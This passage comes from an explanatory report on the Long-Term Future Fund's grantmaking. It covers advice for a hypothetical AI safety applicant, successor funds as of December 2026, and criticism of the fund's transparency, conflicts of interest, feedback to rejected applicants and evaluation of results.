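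Zhang wrote or helped write most of these descriptions, and none explains at length what convinced the decision-maker. The applicant could find such an explanation in the April 2023 report, where Habryka discusses $220,000 in funding for Alex Turner, part of it for interpretability. Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. He considered Turner's work high quality and said it had shown him to be at least partly wrong about a direction he had thought unpromising.

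The main reason in favour of both Smith and Turner was finished work that other people could judge. An applicant would have three reservations to answer. The objection to Smith's grant was that a large company was doing the same thing better. In the period of the last report, the managers also decided to be somewhat stricter about mechanistic interpretability because other funders and employers had become interested in it. Finally, Zhang worried that methods for steering language models might help companies build more capable AI sooner, when writing about $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their research on such methods into academic papers.

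The near misses suggest that a good degree and a sincere interest would leave this applicant close to Zhang's typical borderline case. The best remedy is to get a small result before applying, such as by testing the method on one model, and to publish the code and the failures. A referee should have read that result and be able to say whether it holds up, which is more useful than praise for the topic. The application should also explain why an AI company's own team is unlikely to answer the question within the same six months. An applicant with no result yet could instead ask for a six-week pilot, which would cost about $9,000 at the same rate.

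The budget needs its own justification. Habryka's rule of thumb in 2023 was to take 30% off what industry would pay, then add 20% to 40% for self-employed people to cover costs such as insurance and payroll tax. By that rule, $40,000 for six months suits a self-employed person who could earn roughly $82,000 to $95,000 a year in industry. Habryka was already reconsidering the rule, because money had become scarce after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

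### Where to apply in December 2026

How much the old reasons still matter depends on who reads the application. The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's official successor, has a new team led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation. Parikh is only an adviser. The fund's grants are typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, according to EA Funds. It accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time, mainly for technical AI safety and AI governance. It funds work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

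The invented stipend fits this scope, but the fund's launch post argues that the field has plenty of programmes for developing people and too few new organisations. An applicant who might later start a team or a lasting project should therefore say so.

EA Funds promised quarterly reports with totals by cause area and representative write-ups, and asked people to judge the fund by these rather than by its launch post. It expected to publish the first report before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Once the first report is out, it will be better evidence of this team's views than anything the LTFF wrote.

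The older write-ups are more relevant to Lightcone Commons, because Habryka runs it and he and Parikh both signed up as evaluators for its first round. Evaluators rank the applications they would fund, and donors then choose which evaluators to follow or pick projects themselves. Applicants describe what they are working on, what the money would do and who is involved, and provide some logistical details. Staff give each application an initial rating and run it through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote the text.

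Applications for the first round closed in August, and Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. Under the launch timetable, applications close two months before each quarterly set of recommendations, so an application sent in December would probably get an answer around April 2027. The answer could come sooner, since Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds and some donors give individuals a budget for immediate grants.

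Applicants cannot normally read the evaluations, because even the widest visibility setting an evaluator can choose on the platform excludes them. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that donors may publish their grants and that evaluators may publish their rankings, including how much of each recommendation donors funded. The Lightcone Commons home page now links to a report on what the first round funded. An applicant should start with that report, then look for anything the evaluators have published about their own choices.

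The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh also runs, has the closest ties to the old fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) names it as one of two places where some of the former managers plan to keep making grants part-time. At its launch, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) named technical research, policy and training new people as its priorities. An early version of its *Grants* page listed LTFF grants that its team had recommended, with amounts and one-line purposes, and promised a similar approach. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also planned to put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, so an application to that round may reach the fund too.

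Manifund is the best public source for funders' current reasons. It is a funding website that gives individual "regrantors" budgets to spend on projects they choose, and its project pages show what each regrantor gave and often why. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, raised $115,000 from four regrantors in 2025. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of this because he thought that hands-on experiments are probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart "seems to have executed on it really well". Gavin Leech also explained his $5,000 grant, but Ryan Kidd gave no reason for his $10,000. These comments are much shorter than Habryka's 2019 write-ups, but each appears under the name of the person who chose to spend the money.

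## Criticism of the fund's openness, and the replies

### Publishing too little

Before 2019 the fund published almost nothing. Nick Beckstead, who also made grants for Open Philanthropy, ran it alone until 2018. Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, complained that the fund had made one grant, of about $14,000, in the 17 months since its launch and was holding more than $1 million. CEA staff had promised updates that never came. Donors could also read on the website that the fund would probably keep backing newer organisations, but Beckstead had announced in April that he lacked the time to review unsolicited requests from small new projects. He sent those applicants to another CEA programme, which was closed to applications.

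Beckstead replied that Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make and had more money to give, so he had spent his time there. He later conceded that the website should have said the fund "may" back newer organisations, not that it was "likely" to.

That summer he gave out the money. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists $917,002 in grants from the fund to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the careers service 80,000 Hours and CEA itself. Donors could easily have found all four on their own. A single explanation covered these grants and another $526,000 from a sister fund. An anonymous critic complained that one paragraph and four bullet points were the only justification for more than $1 million.

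In an update on the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds, CEA admitted that it had put other projects first and said it regretted not telling people. It also began displaying each fund's balance. Beckstead had told CEA in April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors had begun in late May, two months before Gaensbauer's post. The post therefore did not prompt the change of managers, but donors could not have known that a change was coming.

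Later critics objected to reports that were delayed or left grants out. When abergal and Jonas_ made public reports optional in 2021, one commenter called the lack of transparency problematic. Another asked whether the fund could at least show what kind of work it was paying for, and the fund later did so for many anonymous grants. Privacy is a good reason to leave out a name, and sometimes a whole grant, but it does not explain why the April 2023 report gives only a one-line purpose for more than a hundred grants whose recipients it names.

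The managers cited their workload in reply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a median response time of 29 days, and longer write-ups might have made applicants wait longer. But the shortage of time was partly a choice, because the fund could have paid for help. In 2019 a reader suggested spending about 5% of its money on staff who would answer questions, coordinate reports and send applicants brief feedback. Habryka thought that hiring someone part-time might be right, but did not know who would manage that person or whether the benefit would justify the salary. Five per cent of the $12.16 million paid out between January 2022 and April 2023 would have been about $600,000.

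Explanations can also hurt the people they describe. In the same report, Caleb Parikh discussed a $72,827 grant to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a workshop with Japanese researchers. Parikh liked the plan but had doubts about integrity and judgement at the company, and worried that the event might give it more influence. Few applicants would want such doubts published beside their name, though other funders would want to know about them.

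### Punishing the people who wrote the most

The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report drew more than 180 comments. Much of the argument was about a $28,000 grant that Habryka recommended for Mikhail Yagudin, who would give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that teaches scientific reasoning, to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. Habryka argued that the book had drawn in many of the community's best people, including some of the fund's managers, and that olympiad participants were able and had not yet chosen careers. The weakest part of the case was the team, since Habryka did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him.

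One critic replied that nothing showed this was among the best uses of $28,000. The critic argued that books about effective altruism cost less than the estimated $43 a set, that olympiad winners could already reason well, and that a newcomer who read about the grant would lose faith in the movement. Habryka answered that the aim was to help the students think, and that it would be wrong to try to recruit school pupils into a movement. He added that the olympiad organisers had read the novel and were happy to hand it out, and he doubted they would hand out the alternatives. Yagudin corrected the critic's impression that he had promised the books before he had the money.

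The exchange cleared up some facts but didn't resolve the main question of how often the book changes what readers go on to do. Habryka's evidence came from people who had joined the community after reading it, so it cannot show how many other readers finished the book and carried on as before.

Another commenter thought the fund should either not make a grant like this or make it privately, because publishing it hurt the movement's reputation. If managers took that advice, the reports would leave out the unusual decisions, which are the hardest for an applicant to guess.

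Some comments were rude. One dismissed Robert Miles's videos as unsuccessful and mocked a personal goal in Lauren Lee's application, which readers could see only because Habryka had quoted it. A reader who admired the report warned that having to defend 14 detailed write-ups against such comments was a strong reason never to write them again. Another predicted that the comments would discourage some people from becoming fund managers, more from publishing their reasons, and the most from answering questions about them. A third disagreed, arguing that people who control so much money need all the criticism they can get.

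The extra work fell mainly on Habryka, the manager who had explained the most. When someone asked why Ought needed $50,000 if it was not short of money, Habryka suggested asking Matt Wage, who had written the short explanation for that grant, but the question went unanswered.

Habryka later wrote that he was quite happy with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well, though he was too busy to review them at length. The comments did not immediately put him off writing, since the August 2019 write-ups were even longer, and he gave other reasons for writing less in 2020. The warning may still have been right about other people, because there would be no record of anyone who read the thread and decided not to become a fund manager.

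### Funding people the managers knew

Habryka recommended $20,000 for independent research by Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. He disclosed this in the write-up and gave two more reasons for caution: the grant rested mainly on his own recommendation, and he had seen no evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could check. He cited Flexman's general promise and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who wanted to work with Flexman. When a reader asked for more, Habryka gave better evidence than any in the write-up: Flexman had made money running a small hedge fund, done research at Brown University and scored well in forecasting tournaments.

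Other ties were easier to miss. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan and mentioned, as part of Srinivasan's experience, that the two had founded a software company together. He did not call this a conflict. Habryka's write-up of the $150,000 for CFAR begins with a note, added later, that he was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR gave LessWrong operational support. He felt free to criticise CFAR and did so at length, noting that its founding staff had left and doubting that its workshops would stay as good. But he was slightly more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals, because he worked one floor away from them.

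Habryka explained in the comments that managers abstained from scoring applications when they had a conflict of interest. Evidently, managers still recommended a housemate and a former business partner for grants.

A reader of the August 2019 report asked what rules the fund had on conflicts of interest. According to Habryka, a manager with a possible conflict described it in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. If a conflicted manager's vote had mattered, the write-up described the connection, and sometimes a colleague with fewer connections added a second assessment. The fund had no firm definition of a conflict. CEA was drafting stricter rules about grants to managers' own organisations, but the draft did not cover most of the other connections managers had been flagging. The reader found Habryka's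 explanation reassuring and wished the report had included it.

Such rules make favouritism harder to hide, but they do little for a capable applicant unknown to the team. Habryka's defence was mostly about time. He estimated that checking strangers properly would have added 250 to 500 hours to the roughly 80 that the managers spent on the April 2019 round. One critic suggested judging proposals blind if there was no time to check applicants, but Habryka expected that, without checks, the average grant would do more harm than good.

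The same critic thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million. Habryka replied that few people had both the judgement and the time. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had only 15 to 20 people assessing grants worth at least $100 million a year, so the fund probably gave each dollar more attention than other funders did. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that applicants did not get equal attention.

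In the August 2019 discussion, a reader noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund supported had little or no public writing, and named several people who did have some, including John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger. Habryka answered that such people rarely applied, while Zhu's networking had brought in some of the others. By 2021 Wentworth had a grant, and Hubinger was the guest manager who explained it. The grant fits Habryka's account, but his answer also suggests that knowing Zhu affected who applied.

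Critics also objected to grants to organizations connected to the funds. In a comment on CEA's update about the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds, a reader calculated that 22% of the $7.4 million given through them had gone to CEA's affiliates. The only direct reply mentioned the new and larger teams of managers but did not discuss the affiliates. A later critic pointed to $177,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund granted in July 2021 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belonged to the same charity as the fund.

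### Feedback for rejected applicants

The fund received almost 100 applications in early 2019 and recommended 23 grants. Habryka offered feedback to any rejected applicant who asked for it in the comments, and promised it privately to about seven more. He would not publish a list of applications that were nearly funded without the applicants' consent, but suggested that future application forms could ask for that consent.

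He also listed common reasons for rejection. Some applicants had overlooked ways their project could do harm. Others had a very ambitious aim but few resources, or past work that did not suggest they could carry out the plan. Some proposals had little to do with effective altruism and seemed to have been sent to many funders at once, and he could not understand others.

The individual feedback was more useful, and replies to it sometimes corrected the manager. The EA Hotel offered cheap lodging in Blackpool, England, to people working on effective altruism projects. Habryka thought its team had been too eager for press coverage. The founder answered that reporters had turned up uninvited and that the hotel had since refused about 20 media requests. Habryka then accepted that his criticism was mostly false. If he had kept his reasons to himself, the mistake could have counted against the hotel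 again in the next round.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute got a less complete answer. Habryka thought its research was good but doubted its impact, partly because he believed it wrote mainly for policymakers. The institute replied at length, listing papers for other audiences and explaining that it would have covered this in its application if it had known the question mattered. Habryka then said he had been broadly in favour of the grant, so his colleagues' doubts had mattered more than his.

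Public feedback could be awkward too. Habryka told ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, that he had had relatively bad experiences with some of its team. ALLFED asked him to explain this in private. Another applicant, who wanted $12,375 to build a database of people working on extreme risks, was repeatedly promised feedback, but none appeared in the thread.

By early 2023 the fund was getting about as many applications each month as it had in that whole round, so Habryka could not have answered everyone this way. The fund later published fictionalised near misses, from which applicants could get a general idea of the threshold for funding, but rejected applicants could not learn which doubt had decided their own case.

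### Whether the reasons predicted results

The fund rarely checked whether its reasons for a grant had been good. Habryka said in 2019 that proper follow-ups would take too much time, and planned to look at past results when people applied again. That approach misses anyone who gave up, changed career or no longer needed money. A reader later suggested a quicker method, in which the fund would send every grantee a form that repeats the goals in their application and asks what happened, then check some of the answers at random.

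Linchuan Zhang did revisit a $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on predictions. The report by Bergal and colleagues includes Zhang's notes from March 2022 and an addendum from June 2023. Zhang had backed the three founders because they were strong engineers and already worked well as a team, and had not relied on play-money markets being valuable. By June 2023 the team was doing as well as Zhang had expected or somewhat better, but Zhang was less sure what the grant had been worth, partly because money for such projects had become much scarcer.

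Sempere's review of early grants was a broader attempt. Sempere searched the web instead of contacting grantees, partly because it took much less work and partly to see how much an outsider could find out. Sempere could not judge six of the 23 grants, so the share that met expectations could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The review did not compare the grants with rejected applications, so these figures cannot show that the managers chose better than someone picking at random from the plausible applications.

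Sempere also kept a fuller version with individual evaluations private, because the evaluations were speculative and a mistaken one could have harmed someone who had taken a sensible risk. The fund used much the same privacy argument for its own reports. The review was not entirely independent, since the idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluated the fund in 2023. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, it then decided to rely on the fund for its recommendations on reducing global catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can belonged to the same charity as EA Funds at the time, so this evaluation was not fully independent either. The decision also concerned the fund as a whole, so it does not show whether a particular reason for making grants, such as a trusted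 reference, helped the fund choose better projects. Giving What We Can does not apply its 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, because the managers and remit have changed.
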